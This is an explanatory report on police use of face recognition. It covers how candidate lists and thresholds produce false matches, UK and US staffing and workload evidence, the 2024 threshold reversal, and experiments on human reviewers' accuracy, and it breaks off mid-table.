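# Police over-reliance on face recognition under time pressure and staff shortages

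## How does a face recognition search lead to an arrest?

Face recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. Police use it mostly to identify unknown people. They search a photograph of the unknown person (the probe image) against a database of known faces (the gallery), which usually holds mugshots. The software returns a candidate list, which ranks the gallery faces most similar to the probe. People then have to decide whether anyone on the list is the person in the probe image, and whether to act on a match.

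The sheriff's office of Pinellas County, Florida, set up the first police face recognition system in 2001, according to Clare Garvie's *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), an article for NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers. Since 2013, British forces have been able to run face recognition searches on the Police National Database, which pools their records. UK law enforcement bodies now make more than 300,000 such searches a year, according to *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, a Biometric Update article on a national inspection.

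A face recognition search takes seconds, but the checks that protect an innocent lookalike from arrest take staff minutes, hours or days, so haste and staff shortages could do damage at this stage. Suppose, for example, that a shop's CCTV camera has filmed a man emptying the till and nobody in the shop knows him.

### From the camera to the candidate list

The officer investigating the case first chooses a frame. In England and Wales, investigators then send the image to a colleague trained in face recognition, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition*. Elsewhere, one officer may do both jobs. An investigator in a hurry could use the first frame that shows a face without looking for a better one. Garvie explains that blur, pixelation, bad exposure, a turned head, a hat or a mask can make the result less reliable. She found no quality standard that applies across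 the United States. In their *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), the US Departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House science office recommended that agencies adopt minimum criteria. The Justice Department has since archived the report.

Many systems also let the user edit the probe. Cropping is a minor change, but Garvie lists investigations in which officers pasted another person's open eyes over closed ones, replaced a mouth and chin with the lower half of a face from the internet, or merged blurry pictures of two people. The software cannot distinguish the original pixels from the additions, so the candidates may look more like the edited image than like the thief.

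Somebody also has to choose which gallery to search. British forces usually search the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science office, or about 19 million images according to the Home Office. An American officer may have several databases to choose from. At this point nobody knows whether the thief is in any of them. A bigger gallery is more likely to include him, but it also contains more people who look like him.

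The software then turns each face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features, and calculates a similarity score for the probe and each gallery face. The scale depends on the product. Cognitec, which supplies the current national search, uses decimals such as 0.8, while Idemia, which will supply its replacement, uses scores in the thousands. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that both photographs show the same man. That chance also depends on whether the man in the probe is in the gallery and how many other people there resemble him, and the score for one pair of faces measures neither. Scores are easy to misread this way, and Garvie cites a comparison of a 75% "match" with an eyewitness who is 75% sure. DHS, DOJ and OSTP advised agencies to train staff in reading scores and to consider carefully whether to display them.

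### Why the list can be full of lookalikes

Two settings determine which candidates the reviewer sees and compares with the probe. One is the length of the candidate list. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec software by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, assumed up to 200 candidates but noted that real lists may be shorter. The other is the threshold, the lowest similarity score at which the system returns a candidate.

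Without a minimum similarity score, the software returns a full list of candidates for every search. It ranks the whole gallery and returns the top of the ranking, so a man whom police have never photographed produces as long a list as a man with ten custody records. If the gallery has no photo of the thief, every candidate is wrong, even though they are among the people who look most like the thief in a collection of millions.

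A threshold helps, but less than one might expect, because each search involves so many comparisons. Assume a false positive rate of one in a million, meaning that for every million comparisons between different people one scores above the threshold. Then:

16,500,000 comparisons × 1/1,000,000 = 16.5 false candidates

So a search of the national database would return about 16 wrong people who score above the threshold. If the thief is in the gallery, he is at best one face among 17. If he isn't, the reviewer still gets about 16 faces, with nothing to indicate that he is missing. To average one false candidate in every ten searches, the rate would have to fall to one in 165 million.

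The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, but tests have found that false matches become more frequent as the gallery grows. Computer Weekly reported the laboratory's 2023 results for live cameras, in which the false match rate rose tenfold, from one per 60,000 people to one per 6,000, when the list grew from 1,000 faces to 10,000.

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, sets the threshold for the national search, not the individual reviewer. It raised the threshold in 2024 after testing showed that the software returned more false positives for some demographic groups. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, according to council documents cited in Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council lowered the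 threshold again within about a month. Some of the lost matches were surely false, but Biometric Update notes that successful matches fell too. The lower threshold misses fewer correct matches but leaves people with more potential matches to check.

### How accurate the software is

Current software is very accurate on good photographs. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the Cognitec software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the Idemia replacement did so every time, and that it returned no false candidates over a range of thresholds.

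The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs ongoing tests of face recognition algorithms that companies submit. In these tests, Cognitec's accuracy improved greatly between 2018 and 2024 for the demographic group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NIST has also found that accuracy depends heavily on the developer, so one product's accuracy figure should not be applied to another.

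The false positive results for the Cognitec software are less comfortable. At a threshold of 0.9 the National Physical Laboratory found none, but the software then returned the right person as its top candidate in only 91.9% of searches. At 0.8, with the person in the probe absent from the gallery, the share of searches that still returned somebody was:

| Person in the probe | Searches with a false candidate |
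|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

These rates are per search, so they can't be compared directly with the one-in-a-million rate per comparison. Dividing them by the 180,000 images in the gallery gives roughly one false candidate per 1.8 million comparisons for Black women and one per 450 million for white subjects. At these rates, a search of 16.5 million images would return about nine false candidates for a Black woman and almost never return one for a white person. This is only a rough guide, since the test gallery held equal numbers from each group and the real one surely does not. The person at risk is someone in the gallery who resembles the person in the probe image.

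The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Liberty Investigates what threshold police use, so it is hard to say which figures apply in practice. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test states that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, which points to a threshold below 0.9.

A larger reason for caution is that the near-perfect results came from good pictures, and a still from a shop's CCTV may not be one. The laboratory's probe images showed 401 people, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Their eyes were open and their whole faces were in view, and the images were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The laboratory used the same image collection again to test a live system (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). A camera above a shop door may catch a small, grainy face looking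 down. POST notes that face recognition does worse on low-resolution and distorted images, and the laboratory warned that scores can change with image quality.

### From the list to the arrest

The reviewer now compares the thief with the candidates and picks one or none. A hurried reviewer could stop at the first plausible face without opening the lower candidates, or forget that they can pick none. Checking a full list of 200 candidates takes 33 minutes at an assumed ten seconds per face, which makes stopping early tempting. DHS, DOJ and OSTP advised agencies to review several top candidates before settling on one. But most American jurisdictions require neither training for this task nor notes on how the reviewer reached a conclusion, Garvie writes, and the candidates' arrest histories may appear beside their photographs. This could encourage the reviewer to choose by criminal record instead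 of by face.

People make many errors with unfamiliar faces even under good conditions, and in a face recognition search they start from a machine's ranking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, or to overlook what the machine does not flag. It could lead a reviewer to choose a candidate because the software ranked it first, or an investigator to trust a name because it came from the software.

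If the reviewer picks a candidate, the investigator receives that candidate as a lead to check. Under most police policies, the lead is not grounds for arrest. The Michigan State Police print this rule in capitals at the top of their reports: "It is an investigative lead only and is not probable cause to arrest." Probable cause is the standard of evidence that American law requires for an arrest. Garvie quotes a similar rule from the New York Police Department, and DHS, DOJ and OSTP recommended the rule to agencies at every level of government. Under the British version, in the Home Office's *Summary*, results are intelligence and not evidence, and investigators must always seek corroboration before they act.

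Corroboration means evidence linking the man to the theft that does not depend on his face, such as fingerprints on the till, phone records that place him nearby, or the stolen cash. A witness picking him out of a photo lineup (photographs of one suspect and several people known to be innocent) is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software selected him for looking like the thief and the witness may choose him for the same reason.

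This step takes the most work and is the easiest to skip, because once the software has returned a name, no technical barrier prevents an arrest. The rule works only if the investigator knows it and has time to follow it, and inspectors in 2026 found that some investigators did not know it.

The arresting officer makes the final decision or, where police need a warrant, a judge does. Garvie notes that warrant applications often fail to mention face recognition explicitly. A judge who doesn't know about the search may miss an earlier shortcut, because they can't ask how good the probe was or who else was on the list.

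### How much time there is to check

The search for the shop thief is retrospective, meaning that police run it on a stored image after the event. In the British procedure, two people look at the result. The method doesn't force them to hurry, because the image remains available and the thief isn't in front of them, though they may have other reasons to. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes a case in which several men forced their way into a vulnerable woman's home. Face recognition produced an identification within 10 minutes, and police arrested a man within 24 hours.

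Live face recognition gives officers far less time. Cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of people police are looking for and alert nearby officers, who must decide whether to stop someone before they walk away. The watchlist is much smaller than a national gallery. The error rate per alert can be low. According to POST, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct.

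In officer-initiated face recognition, an officer photographs a person on a phone and searches the picture on the spot. The version in a six-month pilot by London's Metropolitan Police returns only the top match, and only if it scores above a threshold, according to Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices*. The officer has perhaps a minute or two while the person waits, less time than a reviewer at a desk has. But the officer can retake a bad photograph, ask questions and look at the actual face, whereas the reviewer has only two pictures to compare.

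"Not enough time" can mean either time pressure or workload. Time pressure is a limit on a single comparison or decision, often a matter of seconds. It arises with live alerts and, to a lesser degree, with searches in the street. Workload is the amount of work per officer, and it limits the hours each case receives even when there is no deadline. It is the more likely problem in retrospective searches, where an overloaded investigator may study the face for as long as he likes but never request the phone records. Workload can also create time pressure, since a reviewer with forty searches waiting may set his own deadline for each. An experiment that puts a countdown on face comparisons mainly tests time pressure, while figures on detectives' caseloads mainly concern workload.

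## Do heavy workloads and staff shortages push police toward face recognition?

Heavy workloads and staff shortages probably do push police toward face recognition to some extent, but no published study seems to have measured how much. The claim is that overloaded officers run searches they wouldn't run if they had more time or more colleagues. For this to be true, searches would have to save officers work, and forces under more strain would have to search more than similar forces under less strain. Showing that police are busy and that searches are increasing isn't enough, because the two could have separate causes.

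### How short of staff are the police?

England and Wales have nearly as many police officers as they have ever had. The number peaked at 147,745 in March 2024 and was 1.3% lower two years later, according to the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026).

| | March 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police officers | 146,452 | 145,886 | −0.4% |
| Metropolitan Police officers | 33,293 | 31,495 | −5.4% |
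| Officers in investigations | 22,777 | 23,676 | +3.9% |
| Police staff (civilian employees) | 82,007 | 81,296 | −0.9% |
| Officers with under five years' service | 31.7% | 29.4% | −2.3 points |
| Officers on long-term absence | 4.3% | 4.6% | +0.3 points |

London accounts for the latest fall in officer numbers. LBC's *Number of police officers sacked hits record high, figures show* reported that the Metropolitan Police lost 1,798 officers, while 34 of the 43 forces grew. Outside London the total rose by about 1,200. So the idea that forces are using software to make up for lost officers doesn't fit these figures, except perhaps in London.

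But the evidence of strain is much stronger for officers' workloads, which headcounts don't measure. The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, visited seven forces in 2024 to see how they investigate common offences such as theft. It reported in *Forces must improve the effectiveness of crime investigations* that investigators' workloads were too high, crimes were becoming more complex and investigations were taking longer. Recorded crime per 1,000 people had risen over the previous decade, and officer numbers had not kept pace. Lee Freeman, the inspector responsible, concluded that chief constables lacked the resources to investigate all of these offences to the standard they and the public wanted.

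The inspectorate saw little improvement over the next two years. In its next round of inspections, it rated none of the first 13 forces good at investigating crime and two inadequate, according to Police Professional's *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (2026). Inspectors again found investigators overwhelmed by their workloads. Of the 55,602 people who answered the inspectorate's workforce survey, 45% said they often or always felt burnt out because of work. Professional Security's *Police quality 'often still not good enough'* describes the inspectorate's annual assessment, which found that moving more officers into neighbourhood teams has not always helped because some forces then gave those officers too many crimes to deal with.

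Detective vacancies are harder to measure because the Home Office counts people in post, not empty posts or cases per investigator. The Justice Gap, a magazine about law, reported an inspectorate finding that 14% of detective posts were vacant nationwide, but that figure is several years old and too dated to show current vacancies. More recent evidence is local or qualitative. Northamptonshire's force has a "chronic shortage of detectives", according to Police Professional's *Northamptonshire rated inadequate on crime investigation as victim outcomes fall*. Rowe writes in *Police inspectors on investigation* that inspectors also found forces struggled to recruit and keep investigators, and Greater Manchester Police appointed 12 retired detectives to coach trainees.

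Many of the investigators forces do have are new to the job. The share of officers with less than five years' service rose from 14.4% in 2016 to 36.0% in 2023, after a recruitment drive, and has since fallen to 29.4%. The Home Office warns that these figures somewhat exaggerate inexperience, because some forces count from the start of an officer's current role. Still, the inspectorate found many inexperienced investigators and supervisors. New detectives know fewer local offenders by sight, so software that suggests a name may be more useful to them, but they also have less experience to help them judge whether the suggestion is right.

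American forces have lost a larger share of their officers. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) surveys its members, who include police chiefs and sheriffs, on staffing every year. PERF (2025) found 5.2% fewer officers in January 2025 than in January 2020. PERF (2026) found that numbers rose by 1.4% during 2025, returning to their 2022 level. Together, the two surveys put American staffing about 4% below its level at the start of 2020. This figure is rough, because different agencies may have answered each year and only 197 of the 761 chiefs replied to the latest survey. The trend matches GAO (2026), a report by the US Congress's watchdog, which found that resignations and retirements had reduced staff between 2019 and 2024.

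Chiefs told PERF that they need heavy overtime to cover the shortages. But the surveys count all sworn officers and do not separate detectives or measure caseloads. The American figures are therefore weak evidence of how much time an investigator has for each case, and the British inspections are better evidence.

### Does a search save officers time?

Police and governments say that heavy workloads and staff shortages do push police toward face recognition. The Home Office's 2023 factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition*, cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took around fourteen days without a retrospective search and typically minutes with one. A 2025 Home Office guide with the same title compares two weeks or more of traditional policing with a few hours, or sometimes minutes, using face recognition. Both claim that the technology frees up police time. The guide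 is a little more cautious about the benefits, saying that this "should, in theory" allow officers to investigate more complicated crimes or spend more time on the beat.

These are the users' own claims, and the fourteen days measure how long police wait for a name, not how many hours they work to get it. While a picture of the shop thief circulates around police stations, there may be nobody working on his case for most of the fortnight. A search could therefore cut the wait from two weeks to ten minutes but save only a few hours of labour. The comparison also starts from cases in which police identified someone, so it leaves out the many searches that take staff time but produce no usable candidate. When a search produces a name, the investigator still has to look for corroboration, which takes as long as it did before. A national inspection in 2026 found that police did not know how much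 the searches helped.

Cheshire Constabulary made searching easy for its officers in 2024 by building a search tool into the system they already use to manage crimes and making the tool available on their mobile devices. An officer can choose a frame from the footage, crop it and submit it without leaving that system. When a search succeeds, the software automatically exports the images and footage, which a member of staff used to do by hand. The force spends about £60,000 a year on the scheme, according to the College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025).

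Between June and August 2024, the Cheshire team reviewed 873 cases and identified 126 suspects, or about one for every seven cases. At that rate, the scheme would identify around 500 suspects a year at roughly £120 each. Few investigative methods can be that cheap, but this assumes all 126 identifications were correct, and nobody has published how many were. The College of Policing, which sets standards for police training in England and Wales, lists September 2024 as the scheme's start date, so the summer figures may describe the work that preceded it. The College classes the practice as "untested".

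In Cheshire, three trained members of staff manage the searches, and two of them check every match independently before they discuss it. If quicker submission of pictures leads to more searches and the team stays at three, they will have less time for each search. It is not known whether this has happened.

A Metropolitan Police project in London's West End gives the best direct evidence that limited staff time can lead police to use face recognition. Officers there didn't routinely have the capacity to go through CCTV footage for intelligence. In October 2025 a constable and an analyst began asking camera operators for clear pictures of people behaving suspiciously and submitting them for face recognition searches. By May 2026 they had submitted about 100. Most led to an identification that further checks confirmed, according to the College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition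 as an intelligence-led approach to tackling crime hotspots* (2026).

But the same project also gives the best evidence that staff shortages can limit police use of face recognition. The searches were time-consuming, and footage could arrive faster than the two of them could review it. The College warns other forces that teams under resource pressure may lack the capacity to take part, and that officers who know little about the technology request fewer searches. Being short of staff therefore gave the Metropolitan Police a reason to search but also limited how much it could search. An overloaded officer may search more with a tool on their phone, but may not bother if they have to extract a still, fill in a request and wait for an answer.

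### Who wants police to search more?

Official advice also influences whether officers use face recognition. In 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches. It recommended that by June 2025 every force should have a rule requiring officers to search any images against the national database, and other relevant databases, before closing an investigation. It also commended the forces that searched most, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The National Police Chiefs' Council welcomed the advice.

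The rule makes sense if a case is about to close and the file contains a picture of the offender, because a search takes little effort and the alternative is to give up. But officers may have had no time to look for other evidence in these cases. A name returned by the search could then be the only evidence, and the investigator who receives it may have dozens of other cases. The inspectorate asked for more searches in the same year that it reported excessive workloads, and each successful search would give someone another lead to check.

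The advice also makes it harder to infer officers' motives from the number of searches, because under such a rule an officer would have to search before closing a case whether they had three cases or thirty.

Managers may add to the pressure. Cheshire encourages officers in every department to use the tool and has made searches part of its investigation plans and reviews. The force's lead for face recognition meets area commanders to review the number of successful matches and each team's performance. The figures are also used in quarterly meetings with senior leaders. College of Policing doesn't describe a quota, but officers who know their commander counts matches have a reason to search, however much time they have. Counting successful matches could also discourage reviewers from rejecting doubtful candidates, unless the force also counts matches that prove wrong.

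The government also wants more face recognition searches. When the Home Office consulted on new laws, it said they would let all forces use face recognition "with greater confidence and more often", according to the New Statesman. In 2026 it announced £115m for a centre to spread artificial intelligence through policing. The chiefs' council claims that AI could do six million hours of police work a year, equivalent to 3,000 officers. That estimate covers all kinds of AI, and face recognition's share could be small. It does show that police leaders present AI as a substitute for staff, though whether it works as one is harder to establish.

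Police forces have been running more face recognition searches. UK police ran over 250,000 retrospective searches in 2024. Biometric Update reported that the Metropolitan Police ran 30,000 of them, more than ten times its total for 2019. The national figure has since passed 300,000 a year, an increase of about 20% if the two counts cover the same kinds of search. Police have also extended the searches to less serious matters, including mail theft and anti-social behaviour.

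### Why did police lower the threshold again in 2024?

The clearest case of forces pressing for more leads is the brief rise in the national search's threshold. According to Liberty Investigates, police chiefs learned in September 2024 of a National Physical Laboratory test, which found that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The chiefs' council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced this bias.

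It also removed most of the leads. To see what the fall from 56% to 14% meant in practice, suppose that police make 250,000 searches a year, all at the same threshold:

250,000 × 56% = 140,000 searches with a possible match

250,000 × 14% = 35,000 searches with a possible match

The higher threshold would therefore have removed about 105,000 possible matches a year, some correct and some false. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now produced results of limited benefit. The council acknowledged in its own papers that the change significantly reduced the impact of bias, but also recorded "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". It then reversed its decision.

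The public learned of the bias more than a year after the chiefs did. In December 2025 the Home Office published the laboratory's results and said it had acted on them. The following week Liberty Investigates and the Guardian reported the reversal, based on documents they had seen. The Home Office replied that trained officers carefully review results before any further action, and that the replacement algorithm had no statistically significant bias.

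The reversal shows that forces preferred more leads, even with more false ones and a larger bias. It does not prove that they accepted a less accurate tool because they were overstretched. The complaints that Liberty Investigates quotes are about lost leads, not staff shortages, and a force with plenty of detectives would also object if three quarters of its possible matches disappeared.

The lower threshold also means more checking. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Liberty Investigates that incorrect matches divert police resources. A force whose main problem was a lack of time for checking would have had some reason to keep the higher threshold. Forces wanted the lower one, which suggests either that they thought the extra leads were worth the checking or that checking took little effort. The second possibility is more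 worrying, because a check can take little effort when nobody does it properly.

### What else could explain the growth?

The Metropolitan Police's face recognition searches increased more than tenfold between 2019 and 2024, while the number of officers in England and Wales was rising, so falling staff numbers are unlikely to be the main cause. A shortage of officers relative to the work could still have contributed, since demand rose too. So could inexperience, because the recruitment drive brought in thousands of officers who had never investigated a crime.

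Better software fits the timing well. The Home Office updated the national search algorithm in 2021. Liberty Investigates reported that the number of correct matches increased sevenfold in tests the following year. An officer who had got nothing useful from the old version would have had a good reason to try again, even without a heavy workload. The complaints about the threshold also fit this explanation, since they suggest that forces value the search for the leads it returns.

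Police also have more images to use in retrospective searches, since these can now come from doorbells, dashcams, phones and social media as well as CCTV. The supply of images still limits what face recognition can do. Police Scotland, which uses the same national database, made only 4,006 retrospective searches in 2023–24 across that database and one of child abuse images. Police obtain no image in the vast majority of reported crimes, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner noted, so they cannot use face recognition on those crimes however heavy their workload.

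Marketing by software companies probably explains little of the British growth. Every force already has access to the national search, so companies don't have to persuade chief constables to buy it. Encouragement to use it comes mainly from the Home Office, the inspectorate and the forces' own managers. Marketing could matter more in countries where each agency chooses its own supplier.

Some of these explanations could be part of the workload explanation rather than alternatives to it. A chief constable may pay for a mobile search tool because the force has too few detectives, and managers may then tell officers to use it. Every search would look like the result of easy access and management pressure, although the shortage had caused both. The West End project began in roughly this way. Other forces could have acquired the tool first and justified it later by arguing that it saves staff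 time.

Even in London, people still make most identifications of suspects from images. Between April 2024 and March 2025, the Metropolitan Police received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and identified 10,431 of them. Software made 2,126 of those identifications, and people made the other 8,305, or about 80%. The New Statesman published these figures, which came from a freedom of information request by Mike Neville. He is a former Metropolitan Police detective who founded its unit of super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to remember faces. Neville now trains super-recognisers, so he has an interest in showing that they outperform software.

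The figures don't show how many of the identifications were correct, or how many of the 17,760 images police had tried to identify with software. If police searched every image, the software failed on most of them and people had to identify those instead, but if police searched only a few thousand, it did rather well. The first seems more likely because the force ran 30,000 searches in 2024, though some of those may have used other images. The 80% figure doesn't rule out over-reliance either, because officers can depend on human recognition in most cases and still trust the software too much in the 2,126 where it supplied the name.

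Neville told the magazine that Thames Valley Police had about 40 trained super-recognisers when it arrested the wrong man after a face recognition match, and that it consulted none of them. He blames "institutional laziness" and an unwillingness to question technology, not workload. This is one critic's account of one case, but if he is right, the force already had people who could have checked the match, and hiring more would not necessarily have helped.

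No published study appears to relate a police force's staffing levels or caseloads to how often it uses face recognition, or to how many errors it makes when it does. The obvious study would follow many forces over several years and compare changes in cases per investigator with changes in searches per case that has a usable image. It would have to allow for new software, new rules and the arrival of tools like Cheshire's. It could start with the Metropolitan Police, which lost 5.4% of its officers in a recent year when most other forces grew. If shortages lead police to search more, the Metropolitan Police's searches per usable image should have risen faster than those of the forces that grew.

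To study errors, researchers would also need to know what happened after each search, and some forces don't keep such records. Police Scotland carries out no audits or performance assessments of its retrospective searches, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish police hold almost no data on facial recognition use*. Brian Plastow, the Scottish biometrics commissioner, said this makes it impossible to judge whether the searches are reliable, effective or fair. The pressure on staff may get worse. In November 2026, nine forces in England and Wales were seeking exceptional financial support, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police 'Retreating From Streets' as Chief Constables Warn Major Funding Crisis* (2026).

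## How accurately do people choose from a candidate list?

Since police records are patchy, the best evidence on reviewers' accuracy comes from experiments in which the researchers know the right answer. In the most realistic of these, students and ordinary passport staff got about half of their candidate lists wrong, and specialist examiners got about three in ten wrong. All of these participants worked under little or no time pressure, so any errors caused by haste would be in addition to these.

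### Why are strangers' faces hard to match?

Most people can recognise a friend in a bad photograph because they have seen that face many times and from different angles. With a stranger, they have only the pictures in front of them. Two photographs of the same man may differ in lighting, expression, camera or age, and two different men may have the same haircut and heavy eyebrows. The reviewer has to work out which differences come from the face and which from the photograph.

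People match faces fairly well when the photographs are good and recent. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 untrained people judged whether pairs of clear, front-facing photographs showed the same person, and they were right 89.9% of the time, according to the review of earlier tests in *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025). Both photographs of each person were taken in a single session with different cameras. In the Kent Face Matching Test, which used less controlled photographs taken almost nine months apart on average, accuracy was 66%. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

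Searching a set of faces is harder than judging one pair, since there are more people to confuse with the right one. In a 1999 experiment by Bruce and colleagues, people looking for a face among ten photographs made errors 30% of the time, even though the photographs were taken within minutes of the target picture.

A face recognition search adds another difficulty, because the software fills the list with the closest lookalikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of how gallery size affects this difficulty. As a gallery grows, the similarity scores of the wrong people rise, while the scores of the right people stay about the same. The number of people in the gallery from the same demographic group as the person in the probe matters most. Doubling the number of men makes a man harder to identify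 but hardly affects searches for women.

### How often do reviewers pick the wrong person?

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports the first published test of people using candidate lists drawn from a working system. The researchers used an older version of the Cognitec software to search a gallery of over a million passport images for each of a set of Australian passport application photographs. Each list showed eight faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked lookalike with an earlier passport photograph of the applicant. Participants had to find the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there. The faces appeared in random order so that the software's ranking could not influence participants.

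In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists. There was no time limit per list, but the whole session had to fit into an hour. The students were right on 45.1% of the lists for adults, 41.1% for teenagers and young adults, and 39.0% for children. The adults' earlier photographs were almost ten years old on average, which would have made them harder to match.

The second experiment compared three groups, with a limit of 18 seconds per list:

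| Group | Number of people | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers with limited training | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers checked about 60 candidate lists a day in their jobs, yet they did no better than people who had never used the software. Years of service made no difference either.

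For an innocent person in the gallery, the kind of error matters more than the total. A reviewer who overlooks the thief loses a lead, but one who picks a lookalike gives an investigator the wrong name. White, writing in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), says that the average person in the 2015 study chose the wrong person 40% of the time. The study itself reports that errors were about as common when the applicant was missing from the list as when they were on it. It also gives the differences between examiners and the other groups for each kind of error. These statements are enough to reconstruct the approximate rates, if the 40% covers all lists:

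| | Untrained people | Facial examiners |
|---|---|---|
| **Right person on the list** | | |
| Picks the right person | 48% | 66% |
| Picks somebody else | 28% | 8% |
| Picks nobody | 24% | 26% |
| **Right person not on the list** | | |
| Picks somebody | 52% | 27% |
| Picks nobody | 48% | 73% |

When the right person was missing, untrained people picked somebody about half the time. Out of 100 lists, half of which included the right person, they would have made about 24 correct picks and 40 wrong ones, so a candidate they picked was more likely to be the wrong person than the right one. Examiners would have made about 33 correct picks and 17 or 18 wrong ones. They overlooked the right person as often as everyone else did, but did better because they rejected more lookalikes.

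These figures don't apply directly to police work. The right person may appear on more or fewer than half of police lists, and newer software produces different lists. A third of the faces belonged to children, whom police search for less often, but the students also got more than half of the adult lists wrong. The photographs were better than most CCTV stills, which probably made the task easier than a police reviewer's.

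The experiments set no strict deadline, but they may also understate how accurate careful work can be, because people chose their own pace in a long session. The students in the first experiment took about 50 minutes, including practice, to judge 306 lists, which is less than ten seconds per list and little more than a second per candidate. Their mistakes could not lead to an arrest, and they had hundreds of lists to get through. A police reviewer who spent ten minutes on one list might do better.

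### Do longer lists cause more mistakes?

Police lists can be much longer than eight faces. Merino and colleagues report that in the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, two algorithms each returned 243 candidates, and the reviewer chose the ninth face on one of the lists.

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested how the length of the candidate list affects reviewers. Argueta and colleagues report that the lists had 10, 50 or 100 images and that the participants in one experiment were Australian government employees working as face examiners. Lists of 100 led to fewer correct picks and more false alarms, in which people picked somebody who wasn't the target. People also took longer and felt less confident. This happened to both experienced and inexperienced reviewers.

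A simple calculation shows why false alarms could increase. Suppose that a reviewer has a 1% chance of mistaking any one lookalike for the thief, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one mistake is then:

10 candidates: 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

50 candidates: 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

100 candidates: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Real lists should be less dangerous than this, because the faces further down look less like the probe and are easier to reject. But shortening a list may remove the right person. White and colleagues cite a test on 1.6 million mugshots in which the leading algorithms of the time placed the right person in the top ten in 80% to 97% of searches. With the best algorithm, a list longer than ten could help only in the remaining 3% of searches, and the reviewer would have to reject many more strangers to find those matches.

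Heyer and colleagues also found that quick judgements were more accurate. Their explanation is that people who recognise the target do so quickly, and that people who search the list without success start to guess, which takes longer and produces more errors.

The participants chose how long to take, and people are likely to answer an easy list both quickly and correctly, so the results don't show that reviewers should hurry. A reviewer may need only three seconds if the shop thief's mugshot is a month old and nobody else on the list has his broken nose, but may take a minute and still be wrong if the mugshot is ten years old and four candidates could be him. To measure the effect of haste, an experiment has to impose different time limits on comparable lists.

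Merino and colleagues found a different pattern with blurred faces. Their participants were most accurate when they took six to nine seconds over a pair. They were fastest and least accurate on the worst images, perhaps because they saw too little in them for a longer look to be worthwhile. The difficulty of the pictures could explain the link between speed and accuracy in both studies, although it would have opposite effects on how accurate quick answers appear.

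### Can better software make the reviewer's job harder?

An older algorithm might return a list on which half the men have the wrong nose or are the wrong age, and the reviewer can reject them at a glance. A more accurate algorithm is less likely to include such men, so the faces on its list look more like the thief.

In 2024, Clothier and colleagues compared how accurately people chose from candidate lists produced by older and newer matching software. Argueta and colleagues report that people given the newer software's lists picked the right person less often when that person was present, and rejected the whole list less often when that person was absent.

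Police still have reason to prefer newer software, because a better algorithm is more likely to put the right person on the list and can return fewer wrong people at a given threshold. But the software's accuracy and the reviewer's can't simply be added together, because as the software improves, its remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that a person would make too. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan et al., 2022) suggests that people may help more when the software has missed a correct match, for example because of a mask or an injury, than when it has returned a close lookalike.

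The best evidence on how well people catch these lookalikes is *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on clear, passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people. They set each algorithm's thresholds by how often it would wrongly match two different people, not by a fixed score. They used these thresholds to sort the false matches into three bands, from resemblances that occur once in 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons to those that occur once in 100,000 to a million. They then took each algorithm's three highest-scoring pairs from each band.

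The 801 reviewers had no training in face comparison. Each saw 12 pairs chosen by one of the algorithms, nine showing different people and three showing the same person. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. They had no time limit, though most finished within ten minutes, and they didn't see the algorithm's scores or decisions.

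| How often the software makes such a match by mistake | Different-person pairs that reviewers accepted as the same person | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
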